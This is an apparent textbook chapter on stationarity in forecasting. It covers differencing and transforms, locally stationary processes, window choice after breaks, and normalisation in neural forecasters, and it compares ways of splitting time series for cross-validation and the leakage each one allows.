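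A series is difference-stationary if its changes, X_t - X_(t-1), are stationary but its level is not. The random walk is the simplest case. Hendry and Pretis give inventories and the atmospheric concentration of carbon dioxide as natural examples, because both accumulate past flows. Differencing replaces each value with its change from the value before, which gives the evaluator a stationary series to study. Adding predicted changes to the latest value gives a forecast of the level, but the errors in those predictions add up too. For a random walk with noise variance σ², the error h steps ahead has variance hσ².

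Differencing a series that did not need it adds noise. Suppose X_t is white noise, a sequence of uncorrelated draws e_t with mean zero and variance σ². Its differences, e_t - e_(t-1), have variance σ² + σ² = 2σ². Neighbouring differences share one draw with opposite signs, so their covariance is -σ² and their correlation is -0.5. More generally, if neighbouring values of a stationary series have correlation r, differencing multiplies the variance by 2(1 - r), so it reduces the variance only when r is above 0.5.

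Choosing the wrong one of the two assumptions can badly distort forecast intervals. Suppose a series is a straight line plus white noise with variance σ², and a forecaster who knows the slope treats it as a random walk with drift. Predicting the latest value plus the drift doubles the one-step mean squared error, from σ² to 2σ². Fifty steps ahead, the random-walk model implies a forecast error with a standard deviation of 10σ, while the actual errors have a standard deviation of about 1.4σ.

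The opposite mistake, treating a series with a unit root as trend-stationary, makes the forecast intervals too narrow. Hendry and Pretis forecast the yearly change in carbon dioxide concentration with both a trend-stationary and a difference-stationary model. The central forecasts are close, but the trend-stationary model gives much narrower intervals, and the gap widens with the horizon. Unit-root tests often cannot determine which model is right (see the previous section), so a cautious forecaster might report both intervals.

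Differencing also turns a permanent shift in level into a single unusual change. If a series whose noise has variance 1 rises in level by 5, a forecaster who keeps predicting the old average has an expected squared error of 26 from then on. One who repeats the latest value makes one large error and then returns to an expected squared error of 2. Before the shift, predicting the average was better, with an expected squared error of 1. Hendry and Pretis recommend switching to quickly adjusting methods like this one after a forecast failure. One such method predicted UK GDP much better than a conventional model between 2008 and 2012, though they note that these methods have wider forecast intervals.

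Differencing each of several series can discard information about how their levels are related. If the series are unrelated random walks, differencing loses nothing and prevents a common error. Hendry and Pretis report that the levels of two such series appear significantly correlated in a conventional 5 per cent test about 70 per cent of the time. But some non-stationary series, which economists call cointegrated, accumulate the same shocks, so that a combination of them is stationary. UK real wages and productivity may be an example, because both rose severalfold after 1860 while the share of wages in output moved within a narrow range. A forecaster who uses only the changes in cointegrated series ignores the tendency of an unusually wide gap between them to close.

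### Logs and other changes of scale

Differencing alone does not make a series stationary if the size of its changes grows with its level. Sales that fluctuate by 10 per cent rise and fall by about 10 units when the level is 100 and by about 100 units when it is 1,000. Taking logarithms makes the two fluctuations equal in size. It also turns steady percentage growth into a straight line, and the differences of the logs are approximately growth rates.

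The Box-Cox transformation offers intermediate choices. For positive y, it is

(y^λ - 1)/λ if λ is not 0, and log(y) if λ = 0.

With λ = 1, the Box-Cox transformation only subtracts a constant from the series. Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting*, describe Guerrero's popular method for choosing λ, which splits the series into blocks and looks for the value that makes the relative variability most even across them.

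Converting a forecast back to the original scale can introduce bias. Petropoulos and colleagues explain that medians and other quantiles convert correctly but means do not. If the log of tomorrow's sales is normal with standard deviation 0.5, exponentiating its mean gives the median of sales. The mean of sales is exp(0.5²/2), or about 1.13, times that median. The converted forecast is therefore the best one under absolute error but about 12 per cent too low under squared error.

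Logs also fail when a series contains zeros or negative values. *Stationarity* suggests the inverse hyperbolic sine, which is nearly linear near zero and behaves like a logarithm for large values.

### Periodic stationarity

A process is cyclostationary with period p if its joint distributions stay the same when all dates shift by p steps. Monthly river flow may fit this description with p = 12, and hourly electricity demand with p = 168, the number of hours in a week. With p = 12, every January has the same distribution, which may differ from June's. If the twelve values of each year form one vector, the sequence of vectors is strictly stationary, so the earlier results on averages apply to these yearly vectors.

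The evaluator has to account for the cycle. Errors from January to June may be of little use for estimating the error in December, and ten years of monthly data contain 120 values but only ten for each calendar month.

Seasonal adjustment estimates the repeating pattern and subtracts it. In the classical method that Petropoulos and colleagues describe, a moving average over one full period cancels the seasonal pattern, leaving an estimate of the trend. Subtracting this trend and averaging what remains for each month gives the seasonal component. A centred average needs later observations, which do not exist at the end of the record, so some statistical agencies fill the gap with forecasts. An evaluator who adjusts the whole record before testing gives the forecaster information from after the forecast date, a problem the next section discusses.

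Seasonal differencing is simpler. It subtracts from each value the value one seasonal period earlier, which removes a fixed seasonal pattern and turns a linear trend into a constant. Values in the first period have no earlier value to subtract, so five years of monthly data shrink from 60 values to 48. If a series is a fixed monthly pattern plus white noise with variance σ², forecasting by repeating last year's value gives a mean squared error of 2σ², while averaging the same month over ten years gives 1.1σ².

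Estimating a separate mean for each point in the cycle can give high-variance estimates. With ten weeks of hourly data, each of the 168 means averages ten values and has variance 0.1σ² if the noise is independent. Fitting a constant and ten sine and cosine terms instead would reduce the average variance to 11σ²/1,680, or about 0.007σ². But smooth waves cannot reproduce a sharp jump in demand at eight in the morning, so these estimates may be biased.

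Removing the seasonal mean does not always leave a stationary series. Winter demand may be more variable than summer demand, and the correlation between neighbouring days may also depend on the season. Dividing by a seasonal standard deviation corrects the variance but not the correlation.

### Local stationarity

When a process changes gradually, without a fixed trend or cycle, a forecaster can assume that it is nearly stationary over short stretches. Rainer Dahlhaus introduced the standard theory of locally stationary processes in 1997. In his later overview, Dahlhaus (2011), in *Locally Stationary Processes*, starts with an autoregression whose parameters vary:

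X_t = φ(t/T) X_(t-1) + σ(t/T) e_t,

where T is the length of the record, e_t is independent noise, and φ and σ are smooth functions of the position t/T between 0 and 1. Near position u, the process is close to a stationary autoregression with the fixed parameters φ(u) and σ(u). The approximation error is of order |t/T - u| + 1/T.

Suppose the autoregressive coefficient φ falls steadily from 0.8 to 0.5 over 3,000 days. Around day 1,500 the series behaves like a stationary autoregression with φ = 0.65, because φ stays within 0.01 of that value for 100 days on either side. An analyst can estimate φ from this segment with ordinary methods for stationary data, then shift the segment and re-estimate to trace how φ changes.

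In the theory's asymptotic limit, the functions φ and σ stay the same as T grows, so a longer record contains more observations of the same history instead of later dates. Dahlhaus acknowledges that this does not describe how the process would physically continue. Local stationarity therefore justifies estimates within the record, but forecasting also requires assuming that the parameters will not change much between the end of the record and the target date.

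A segment centred on the date of interest has a helpful symmetry. If a mean drifts in a straight line, values before and after the centre are wrong in opposite directions, and the errors cancel. A forecaster only has past values, so the errors all point the same way. Suppose the mean rises by 0.01 standard deviations per step and the noise is independent. Averaging the last N observations to estimate the next mean gives a mean squared error, in units of the noise variance, of

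1/N + [0.01(N + 1)/2]².

This is 0.103 for N = 10, 0.057 for the best choice, N = 27, and 0.265 for N = 100. A forecaster who used 100 observations would therefore do much worse than one who used 10.

Locally stationary models can include breaks. Dahlhaus and Polonik (2009), in *Empirical spectral processes for locally stationary time series*, allow the parameter functions to jump. But a segment that spans a jump still contains data from two regimes, and shortening it helps only once it lies entirely on one side of the jump.

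### Convergence to a stationary distribution

Some processes are non-stationary only because of how they started. A process is asymptotically stationary if its joint distributions approach those of a stationary process as time passes. Many computer simulations behave this way, and a queue that is empty when an office opens may too.

Take the autoregression with φ = 0.8 and unit noise variance, but start it at X_0 = 0. Each variance is 0.64 times the previous one plus 1, so

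Var(X_t) = (1 - 0.64^t)/0.36.

The variance rises from 1 to 1.64, 2.05, 2.31 and 2.48, approaching its stationary value of 2.78. It is within 1 per cent of that value after eleven steps. With φ = 0.98, the variance would take about 114 steps to come within 1 per cent of its stationary value.

Long-run averages still converge to the values of the stationary process, because a finite start-up period has less and less weight as the series gets longer. If a forecaster always predicts zero, the expected average squared error is 1.90 over the first five dates but 2.73 over the first hundred. Forecasters usually prepare such a series by discarding the early observations, which removes little data when convergence is fast. When convergence is slow, the start-up period may take up most of a short record.

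A good forecaster may not need to discard anything. The prediction 0.8X_t has an expected squared error of 1 from the first date, because the rule linking neighbouring values never changes. In his notes, Shalizi calls such a process conditionally stationary, meaning that the distribution of the next value given the past stays the same even though the distribution of the value itself does not. He places periodic series in the same category and considers conditional stationarity all that forecasting needs.

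### Stationary forecast errors

An evaluator who only wants to estimate future loss needs to assume only that the forecaster's errors are stationary, not the series itself. As shown earlier, the "no change" forecast of a random walk meets this condition. The same forecast also meets it for a line with slope b plus white noise with variance σ², where its error is b + e_t - e_(t-1), with an expected square of b² + 2σ² at every date. The evaluator can therefore use the recorded losses directly, without detrending the series.

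This assumption is specific to one forecaster on one series. Another method's losses may drift on the same data, as they would for a forecaster who always predicted the first year's average. Whether the assumption holds also depends on the choice of loss. If sales grow by 7 per cent a year and errors remain a constant percentage of sales, squared errors in units sold roughly quadruple every ten years, while squared percentage errors keep the same distribution. Using percentages restores stationarity but changes what the loss measures, because a 5 per cent error then counts equally whether the firm was selling a thousand units or a million.

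### How much history to use after a break

When a process has a structural break, a forecaster can discard the data from before the break. This avoids bias from the old regime but leaves fewer observations. *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (Pesaran and Timmermann, 2006) shows that it is often better to keep some of the older data, because the reduction in variance can outweigh the added bias.

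A shift in the mean is the simplest case. Suppose there are k independent observations since the mean shifted by d, and the noise has variance s². Their average estimates the new mean with mean squared error s²/k. Adding m older observations pulls the average towards the old mean by md/(k + m), so the mean squared error becomes

s²/(k + m) + [md/(k + m)]².

Setting this below s²/k and simplifying gives the condition

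d²/s² < 1/k + 1/m.

If d²/s² is at most 1/k, adding any number of older observations improves the estimate. If it is larger, only a limited number helps. For example, when k = 20 and d = 0.3s, d²/s² is 0.09, which exceeds 1/k = 0.05, and adding up to 24 older observations improves the estimate.

| Older observations used (m) | Variance | Squared bias | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 0 | 0.050 |
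| 8 | 0.036 | 0.007 | 0.043 |
| 25 | 0.022 | 0.028 | 0.050 |
| 80 | 0.010 | 0.058 | 0.068 |

All errors are in units of s². Under Pesaran and Timmermann's formula, the best share of older data is s²/(2kd²), which is 28 per cent here, or m of about 8. For a shift of one standard deviation, at most one older observation would help, and only slightly.

The gain also looks smaller in the forecasts. The next observation has its own noise of variance s², so using eight older values lowers the forecast's mean squared error by less than 1 per cent, from 1.050 to 1.043.

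Serial dependence strengthens the case for using older data. If the noise follows the autoregression with φ = 0.8, the average of 20 observations has variance 0.35s², compared with 0.05s² for independent noise. Even using an unlimited amount of older data, which would produce an error of d², is then better than using the recent segment alone for shifts up to 0.59s. With independent noise, the limit is 0.22s.

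These calculations assume that the date and size of the break are known. Pesaran and Timmermann tested what happens when both must be estimated, using 5,000 simulated samples per case. In one case, a regression coefficient rose from 1 to 1.5 after 75 of 100 observations. Using only the data after the true break date reduced the mean squared error to 0.75 times the error from using all the data. When the date was estimated, the ratio was 0.86. Using the estimated date and size in the formula for the best window was slightly worse, with a ratio of 0.88.

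Averaging forecasts from windows with many different starting points, without using the break date, did better than both, with a ratio of 0.79. When the coefficient rose from 1 to 2 instead, the break was easier to locate, and the post-break method did far better than averaging, with a ratio of 0.40 compared with 0.56. When there was no break, averaging reduced accuracy by about 3 per cent.

A forecaster can therefore reasonably discard the data from before a large, well-documented break, such as a change of tariff, and average forecasts from several estimation windows when the evidence for a break is weak. The formula is more useful for judging how large a shift must be before including older data makes forecasts worse.

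### Normalisation inside neural forecasters

Neural forecasters often make a similar adjustment automatically. A network usually reads a fixed number of recent values, its look-back window. The older practice was to subtract one mean and divide by one standard deviation, both computed from all the training data, which works badly if the level later changes. In 2022, Kim and colleagues proposed reversible instance normalisation, or RevIN, which uses the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each window instead. In the notation of Berthelier, Nabil and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reversible Instance Normalization*, the network receives

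α(x - μ)/σ + β,

where α and β are two numbers it learns in training. Reversing these steps on the output returns the forecast to the original scale.

If the whole series rises by 1,000, the network receives the same input as before, and its forecast also rises by 1,000. The method relies on an assumption much like local stationarity. The level and scale may change, but the relation between a normalised window and the normalised values that follow must stay the same.

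That assumption fails when the level carries information. Suppose a power station can produce at most 100 megawatts. The windows 40, 50, 60 and 80, 90, 100 both become -1, 0, 1 after normalisation. If the network forecasts 70 after the first window, it must forecast 110 after the second, which is more than the station can produce. Berthelier and colleagues give a similar example of saturation.

They also tested each part of RevIN separately by training PatchTST, a widely used transformer network for forecasting, with several kinds of normalisation and otherwise identical settings, usually with five random starts. The table gives the mean squared error for one forecasting task, predicting the next 24 values from the previous 168 for known users on later dates.

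| Dataset | One mean and scale for all data | RevIN | RevIN, with training loss on the normalised scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 20.56 | 8.52 | 4.92 |
| Solar | 2.30 | 1.47 | 1.47 |
| Traffic | 6.96 | 8.10 | 8.07 |

RevIN more than halved the error on the electricity dataset but raised it by about 16 per cent on traffic. Berthelier and colleagues suggest that the traffic error rose because the distributions already differed little between sensors and periods, and normalising each window moved the training and test distributions further apart. Removing α and β made almost no difference. Some recent models already omit them and train on the normalised scale, and these results support both choices.

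Per-window normalisation remains the default in 2026, but newer work has identified further weaknesses, including sensitivity to extreme values. If a window contains 99 values with standard deviation 1 and a single spike of 100, its standard deviation becomes about 10, and normalisation shrinks the ordinary variation to a tenth of its usual size. Fu and Yang (2025), in *Noise or Signal?*, found that RevIN's mean squared error rose by 683 per cent on data with extreme outliers. A constant window causes the opposite problem, because its standard deviation is zero. Berthelier and colleagues removed such windows, which often came from missing values recorded as zeros.

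RevIN also leaves the shape of the distribution unchanged, because subtracting one number and dividing by another cannot correct skewness or heavy tails. *NoRIN* (Zhang and Xiao, 2026) replaces this linear step with an inverse hyperbolic sine that has one parameter for skewness and one for tail weight. When Zhang and Xiao trained these parameters together with the network, the transformation drifted back towards the linear one within a few epochs (passes through the training data), so they chose the parameters separately, based on the error on validation data.

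Zhang and Xiao compared this method with linear ones across six networks, five datasets and three horizons, and found an improvement with a p-value below 10^(-14). But the 90 combinations use only five datasets, so they provide much less evidence than 90 independent comparisons would. The result supports trying a nonlinear transformation on skewed data, but the p-value overstates the evidence that the method would also help on a new dataset.

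### Test-time adaptation

Normalisation adjusts the data but leaves the trained network unchanged. Test-time adaptation updates a small part of the network during use, without waiting for the outcomes of its forecasts.

*Test-Time Adaptation for Non-stationary Time Series* (Wu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) compares three versions of a small convolutional network. The first stays frozen. The second recalculates the means and standard deviations in its normalisation layers from recent inputs. The third trains only the scale and shift parameters of those layers, for a few steps at each date.

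Training without outcomes requires a substitute for forecast error. When predicting a number, the network adjusted its parameters so that slightly altered copies of the same input gave similar forecasts. When predicting whether a price would rise or fall, it also adjusted them to push its probabilities closer to 0 or 1. Neither goal guarantees accuracy, since a network can become more consistent and confident while still being wrong. As a safeguard, when its uncertainty was unusually high, the network skipped these training steps and only recalculated the means and standard deviations.

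Wu and colleagues report that training the scale and shift parameters reduced errors under gradual drift in a series of electricity-transformer measurements with artificial shifts. Abrupt changes in the seasonal pattern remained very difficult, even with recalculated statistics. Their error table lists a different version of the network for each type of shift, so it does not show which version was best for any of them.

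In the market experiments, the networks trained on daily data from 2000 to 2016 and predicted the direction of the next day's move from 2020 to 2025. SPY and QQQ are funds that follow the S&P 500 and Nasdaq-100 share indices.

| Version | SPY | QQQ | Euro-dollar rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 50.4% | 50.3% | 51.6% |
| Recalculated means and standard deviations | 49.8% | 52.5% | 52.0% |
| Trained scale and shift | 51.2% | 46.3% | 51.6% |

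Six years contain about 1,500 trading days, so each percentage has a standard error of about 1.3 points. On SPY and the euro-dollar rate, both adapted versions differ from the frozen network by less than that. On QQQ, the trained version did clearly worse than a coin toss.

Wu and colleagues also compared average losses, which take the predicted probabilities into account. Recalculating the statistics significantly reduced the loss on both share funds, while training the parameters significantly increased it. On SPY, the trained version had the highest accuracy but a higher loss than the frozen network, possibly because its wrong predictions were too confident. For the euro-dollar rate, the paper describes recalculation as significantly better, but under the paper's own sign convention, the test statistic indicates the opposite.

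They recommend recalculating the means and standard deviations by default, and training parameters only when validation results support it. The share-fund results are consistent with this advice, but the two funds hold many of the same companies and usually move together, so they are close to a single test. The stronger lesson is that extra adaptation can do harm when the signal is weak.

If a network updates itself daily, the errors of its frozen version do not estimate its future loss. The evaluator has to run the complete procedure through the historical record, including every update and every use of the safeguard, using only the data available at each date.

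## Splitting a series to estimate forecast error

To test a forecaster on historical data, an evaluator must choose, for each test date, which other dates to train it on. Most of the examples below use 1,000 daily values and forecast one day ahead.

### Schemes that keep the time order

The simplest scheme is a single holdout. The evaluator fits the forecaster on days 1 to 700, freezes its parameters, forecasts each of days 701 to 1,000 from the actual values before it, and averages the 300 losses. This average is a good estimate of future loss if the losses are stationary from day 701 into the period of use and mix fast enough for 300 of them to estimate the mean accurately. If the losses are correlated like the autoregression with φ = 0.8, their effective sample size is only about 33. A single holdout also covers one stretch of history, which may have been unusually calm.

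Rolling-origin evaluation makes forecasts from successive dates, using only the data available at each date. With an expanding window, the evaluator fits the model on days 1 to 700 and forecasts day 701, then fits it on days 1 to 701 and forecasts day 702, and so on. With a fixed window, the fitting data are days 1 to 700, then days 2 to 701 (the previous section discussed how long the window should be). Refitting every day can take a lot of computation, so an evaluator may refit less often, for example every 30 days. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) lists "time series cross-validation" and "prequential evaluation" as other names for the scheme.

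If the series is strictly stationary, a fixed window with daily refitting gives strictly stationary losses, because each loss is the same function of 701 consecutive values. If the series is also ergodic, the average loss converges, and a mixing rate lets us estimate its standard error. With an expanding window, the forecaster usually improves as the record grows, so early losses tend to be higher than later ones. Neither method requires the test data to be independent of the fitting data. In real use, the forecaster also predicts the day right after its fitting data end, so any advantage from that closeness is genuine.

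Longer horizons make it easy to fit a model to outcomes that were not yet known on the forecast date. On day 700, a model that predicts ten days ahead can be fitted only to pairs of dates whose outcome is already known, and the latest such pair links day 690 to day 700. If the evaluator builds all the pairs first and splits them by starting date, the fitting data will include pairs that start on days 691 to 699, whose outcomes came after day 700. *lassopack* (2019) describes a package for the statistical software Stata and sets out the rolling scheme for any horizon, with either kind of window.

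Repeated holdout draws the forecast date at random several times. Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetic (2020), in *Evaluating Time Series Forecasting Models*, fit on the 60 per cent of the record before each date and test on the 10 per cent after it. In a record of 1,000 days, the date must fall between days 600 and 900, so all testing is in the last 400 days. The losses need to be stationary only over those 400 days, which helps if the process changed earlier. But ten test periods of 100 days must overlap heavily within 400 days, so they provide much less evidence than ten separate periods would.

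### Cross-validation

Cross-validation tests on every part of the record, including dates that come before some of the fitting data. The evaluator first turns the series into rows. For a forecaster that uses the last p values, the row for day t contains the target X_t and the inputs X_(t-1), ..., X_(t-p). With p = 5, the 1,000 values give 995 rows.

In random K-fold cross-validation, the evaluator shuffles the rows, divides them into K equal folds (often ten), and predicts each fold with a forecaster fitted on the others. This yields 995 losses instead of 300, and with ten folds every fit uses 90 per cent of the rows. But the evaluator must also assume that the relation between inputs and target stays the same over the whole record, because a forecaster fitted partly on days 600 to 1,000 may be tested on day 300. *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection* (2009) explains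 that the test rows are meant to stand in for new data, with the same distribution as the fitting data but independent of them.

Blocked cross-validation splits the record, without shuffling, into ten blocks of about 100 consecutive rows and tests on each block after fitting on the other nine. It still requires stationarity over the whole record, but dependence between test and fitting data matters mainly near the edges of a block. The series therefore has to mix fast enough that even rows much less than a block apart are nearly independent.

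The h-block version also drops the rows next to the test data. *Econometrics of Machine Learning Methods in Economic Forecasting* (2023) gives the steps for testing one date at a time. To test on date t with a gap of l, the evaluator fits the model on dates 1 to t - l - 1 and t + l + 1 to T, the last date, then predicts date t. The average loss over all t is the error estimate. With l = 0, this is ordinary leave-one-out cross-validation. Racine's hv-block version (2000) tests on a whole block and drops h rows on each side. Both methods require the series to be stationary over the whole record and the dependence to have nearly disappeared across the gap.

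### How a random split leaks information

Leakage means that the forecaster benefits in testing from information it would not have in use. A Gaussian autoregression with φ = 0.9 and noise variance σ² shows how a random split causes it. The best one-step forecast is 0.9X_(t-1), with error variance σ². Now suppose that both neighbours of day t are in the fitting data, with X_(t-1) = a and X_(t+1) = b. The probability density of X_t at x is then proportional to

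exp{-[(x - φa)² + (b - φx)²] / (2σ²)}.

Inside the square brackets, x² has the coefficient 1 + φ², so X_t is normal with variance σ²/(1 + φ²). With φ = 0.9, the error variance is 0.55σ² for filling in a missing day, compared with σ² for forecasting the next one.

A forecaster can exploit this if its input is the date. One example is a smoother that estimates each day from the nearest days in its fitting data, using the best possible weights. In random tenfold cross-validation, both neighbours of a test day are in the fitting data about 81 per cent of the time. The table compares the smoother's mean squared error as estimated under each scheme with its error in use.

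| How the error is measured | Mean squared error, in units of σ² |
|---|---|
| Random tenfold cross-validation | 0.59 |
| Ten blocks of 100 days | 4.9 |
| Ten blocks, with ten days dropped on each side | 5.2 |
| In use, fitted once and applied to the next 100 days | 5.0 |
| In use, refitted every day to predict the next day | 1.0 |

The random split gives the smoother an error below 1.0, which no forecaster could achieve, since even the true autoregression has an error of 1.0. An evaluator who used this split to choose between them would pick the smoother. The blocked schemes estimate the smoother's error closely if it is fitted once and used for 100 days. They greatly overestimate its error if it is refitted daily, and only a rolling-origin evaluation with daily refitting would measure that error correctly.

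### How wide the gap should be

Neighbouring rows share values. With five lags, the row for day 500 contains days 495 to 500, and the row for day 505 also contains day 500. Dropping five rows on each side of a test row removes all the rows that share values with it. But the next remaining row begins on day 501, and the correlation between days 500 and 501 is 0.9. With p lags, the evaluator must drop p + n - 1 rows on each side to keep the values in the fitting rows at least n steps from those in the test row.

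The mixing coefficients give a guide to n. If the loss always lies between 0 and M, the expected loss on a test row differs from its value on an independent copy of that row by at most M × beta(n) when all the fitting data lie on one side. With fitting data on both sides, the limit is 3M × beta(n). For the two-state chain with switching probability 0.1, beta(20) is 0.006, so twenty steps limit the difference to less than 2 per cent of M. (Squared error has no upper limit, so the bound does not cover it directly.)

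The gap must be wider when dependence fades more slowly. In the autoregression with φ = 0.9, correlations fall to 0.35 after ten steps, 0.12 after twenty and 0.04 after thirty. If the series has long memory, no practical gap makes the test data nearly independent of the rest.

Wide gaps leave less data for fitting. Dropping 30 days on each side of a single test day leaves 939 of 1,000 days, but only 39 of 100. In the shorter record, the estimated error may rise simply because the forecaster has so little data. Since nobody can verify the mixing rate from the record, an evaluator can try several gaps and report how much the estimate changes.

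A rolling-origin evaluation needs no gap between the training and test data when the latest data are available immediately. If the data arrive ten days late, the evaluation should include the same delay.

### Why random folds can work for autoregressions

The date smoother used values from both sides of the test day, but an autoregressive forecaster takes only earlier values as inputs, which can make random folds acceptable. Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo (2018) conclude in *A note on the validity of cross-validation for evaluating autoregressive time series* that standard K-fold cross-validation is possible for purely autoregressive models if their errors are uncorrelated.

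Take the first-order case, and let φ̂ be the coefficient estimated from the other folds. The error on a held-out row is

X_t - φ̂X_(t-1) = e_t + (φ - φ̂)X_(t-1).

Its expected square has three parts:

E[e_t²] + 2E[(φ - φ̂)X_(t-1)e_t] + E[(φ - φ̂)²X_(t-1)²].

The noise contributes σ² whatever the forecaster does, and the last term comes from error in estimating φ. Cross-validation estimates the forecast error correctly if the middle cross term is zero. If φ̂ were a fixed number, the cross term would equal 2(φ - φ̂)E[X_(t-1)e_t], which is zero because the noise is uncorrelated with earlier values. In a long record φ̂ is nearly fixed, so the cross term is nearly zero. Including later rows in the fitting data then adds almost no bias, even though they contain X_t.

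In a short record the argument is only approximate. The row for day t + 1 is usually in the fitting data, and its input X_t contains e_t, so φ̂ depends on noise that is supposed to be new in the test. Lusompa (2025), in *A Note on the Finite Sample Bias in Time Series Cross-Validation*, shows that the cross term is generally not zero in finite samples, even if every error has mean zero given all the earlier ones. Lusompa says that Bergmeir and colleagues assumed the cross term was negligible, and that their argument about uncorrelated errors applies instead to the error added by estimating φ.

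The cross term is exactly zero for the last observation, because no later row can carry its noise into the estimate. The same reasoning applies at every date of a rolling-origin evaluation. In cross-validation, the bias can differ between models and so change which one scores best. The bias disappears as the record grows, and Lusompa does not estimate its size. The result therefore supports caution with short records and models that score similarly, but it does not rule out random folds altogether.

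Correlated errors cause a larger problem. Suppose a forecaster ignores the lag and predicts the average of all the other values. For a record of 100 values with φ = 0.9, scaled to variance 1, leave-one-out cross-validation gives an expected squared error of 0.84. The actual error is 0.99 for the next day and 1.17 for a day in the distant future. The estimate is too low because the average includes the test day's neighbours on both sides.

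Too many lags are therefore safer than too few. Petropoulos and colleagues say that the cross-validated error is accurate if the fitted model's errors are uncorrelated, especially for overfitted models. This advice suits a linear autoregression with a few unnecessary lags, but it is risky for a very flexible method that can memorise rows. In a smooth series, the inputs for days 500 and 501 are nearly the same, so the method can match a row to its neighbour and copy the neighbour's target. Its errors on the fitting data may be almost zero, and checking them for correlation would then reveal little about leakage.

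The check is easy to run for ordinary autoregressions. An R function by Caceres and Hyndman, in *CVar*, performs K-fold cross-validation with random or blocked folds. It also applies a Ljung-Box test for whether the residual correlations, up to lag 24 by default, are larger than expected by chance. A rejection is a good reason not to trust the cross-validated error, but a failure to reject is weaker evidence that the error is reliable, particularly when the series is short.

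For mixing series, *Bootstrapping Generalization Error Bounds for Time Series* (2017) proves that the K-fold estimate with a fixed number of folds converges to the true risk and is asymptotically normal under its conditions. This kind of argument requires the fitted forecaster to converge to a fixed rule as the record grows. The date smoother never does, because it relies on the nearest days however long the record is. Even where the theory applies, *Cross-validatory model selection for Bayesian autoregressions with exogenous regressors* (2023) cautions that large-sample results don't account for how much sampling variability affects accuracy in finite samples.

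### Leakage that a time-ordered split does not prevent

Preparing the data before splitting them can leak information even when every test date comes after the fitting data. Suppose a series is white noise, so no forecast can beat its mean, and the evaluator smooths the inputs with a centred three-day average. Today's average then includes tomorrow's value, and a forecaster that uses it appears to reduce the mean squared error by a third. Seasonal adjustment with centred averages has the same flaw. Scaling by the mean and standard deviation of the full record is usually less harmful, but it still leaks some information about later levels. Repeating every such step within each fit, using only the data allowed in that fit, prevents these leaks. For economic series, this includes using the figures as first published rather than their later revisions.

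A time-ordered split can also test a model on later data without testing it on new conditions. Suleiman, Serpoosh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Near-Perfect Accuracy Claims*, examined a classifier, not a forecaster, that detects pipeline leaks from short windows of pressure readings. Accuracy was 93.3 per cent under a split by time, which kept every flow condition in both the training and the test data. It fell to 62.6 per cent when they held out one of the fifteen conditions at a time, and to 59.1 per cent when they also removed the flow speeds from the inputs. False alarms rose from zero to 34.1 per cent.

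The higher figure is a fair estimate if the pipeline will only run under those fifteen conditions, but badly misleading if it will run under new ones. Suleiman and colleagues cite a wind-speed forecasting study in which a poor cross-validation design inflated reported performance by 20.5 per cent.

### Which scheme comes closest to the true error?

Cerqueira and colleagues compared eleven versions of these schemes on 174 real series and three kinds of synthetic series. The real series, from fields such as finance, energy and meteorology, each had at least 500 observations, and the researchers cut the longest to 4,000. A wavelet test classed 97 of the real series as stationary and 77 as non-stationary. For each series, they used every scheme to estimate a forecaster's root mean squared error from the first 70 per cent of the record. They then refitted the forecaster on all of that 70 per cent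 and took its error on the remaining 30 per cent as the true value.

The synthetic series were all stationary, with 200 values each and 1,000 simulations per kind. Rolling origin in blocks with a gap ranked best for a third-order autoregression, and the hv-block scheme was best for a moving average. The schemes differed little for a seasonal autoregression.

On the stationary real series, blocked cross-validation came closest to the true error on average, and a Bayesian test favoured both blocked and hv-block cross-validation over repeated holdout. On the non-stationary series, repeated holdout was clearly the most accurate and random K-fold had the worst average rank. Repeated holdout may have done best there because it tests only on the later part of the record and always fits on the same large share of it, whereas the first fit in a rolling scheme with ten blocks uses only a tenth of the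 data. Random K-fold tended to understate the error, as expected from the leakage example, while most of the other schemes overstated it.

The finding about random folds on stationary series is less certain. *Evaluating time series forecasting models* (Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič, 2019), an earlier version of the study, used 62 real series and ranked random K-fold first on the 31 labelled stationary. In the later version's larger collection, random K-fold was among the worst methods on such series. The labels are also uncertain, because a series that passes a wavelet test may still be non-stationary. In both versions, random folds did badly on series that failed the test.

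### Which scheme picks the best forecaster?

A scheme can misjudge every error and still rank the forecasters correctly, for example by understating all the errors by 10 per cent. Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares (2021), in *Model Selection for Time Series Forecasting*, therefore tested selection separately. On 3,111 real series, they had ten schemes each choose among 50 autoregressive models, ranging from linear regressions to random forests and small neural networks. The shortfall in the table is the percentage by which the chosen model's error on later data exceeded that of the best of the 50. Cerqueira and colleagues describe the table's averages as medians.

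| Scheme | Picked the best model | Shortfall, all series | Shortfall, series under 1,000 observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling origin in blocks, expanding window | 9% | 0.28% | 1.39% |
| Blocked cross-validation | 10% | 0.29% | 1.34% |
| hv-block cross-validation | 10% | 0.30% | 1.28% |
| Random K-fold | 9% | 0.32% | 1.30% |
| Repeated holdout | 8% | 0.35% | 1.40% |
| Single holdout | 7% | 0.58% | 2.25% |

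Random choice would find the best model 2 per cent of the time. All the schemes did better than that, but they usually chose another model, typically with a small loss of accuracy. Only the single holdout did clearly worse than the others, with about twice the loss of the best schemes. Every scheme also made large errors on some series, so an evaluator with only one series to forecast can't rely on the small median loss.

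Random K-fold did almost as well as the best schemes here, even though it estimates the size of the error poorly. But all 50 models used only past values of the series as inputs, so none could interpolate from the date. The experiment therefore left out the kind of forecaster that benefits most from a random split. The shortfall is also more likely to be small when many of the candidates are variants of the same method and perform about equally well.

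### Choosing a scheme

Rolling-origin evaluation should be the default, with the same horizon, refitting schedule and data delays as in the planned use. The test dates should cover several distinct periods. The main reason to use another method is that the series is too short to provide enough test dates.

| Situation | Scheme | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Long record | Rolling origin | Whether the losses drift over time |
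| The process may be changing | Rolling origin or repeated holdout, on recent data | Whether the test periods give similar errors |
| Short record, stationarity plausible | Blocked or hv-block cross-validation | Whether the estimate changes as the gap widens |
| Short record, stationarity plausible, linear autoregression | Random K-fold is acceptable | Whether the residuals are uncorrelated |
| The date is an input, or the method can memorise rows | Rolling origin, or hv-block if the record is short; never random folds | Whether the horizon matches the planned use |
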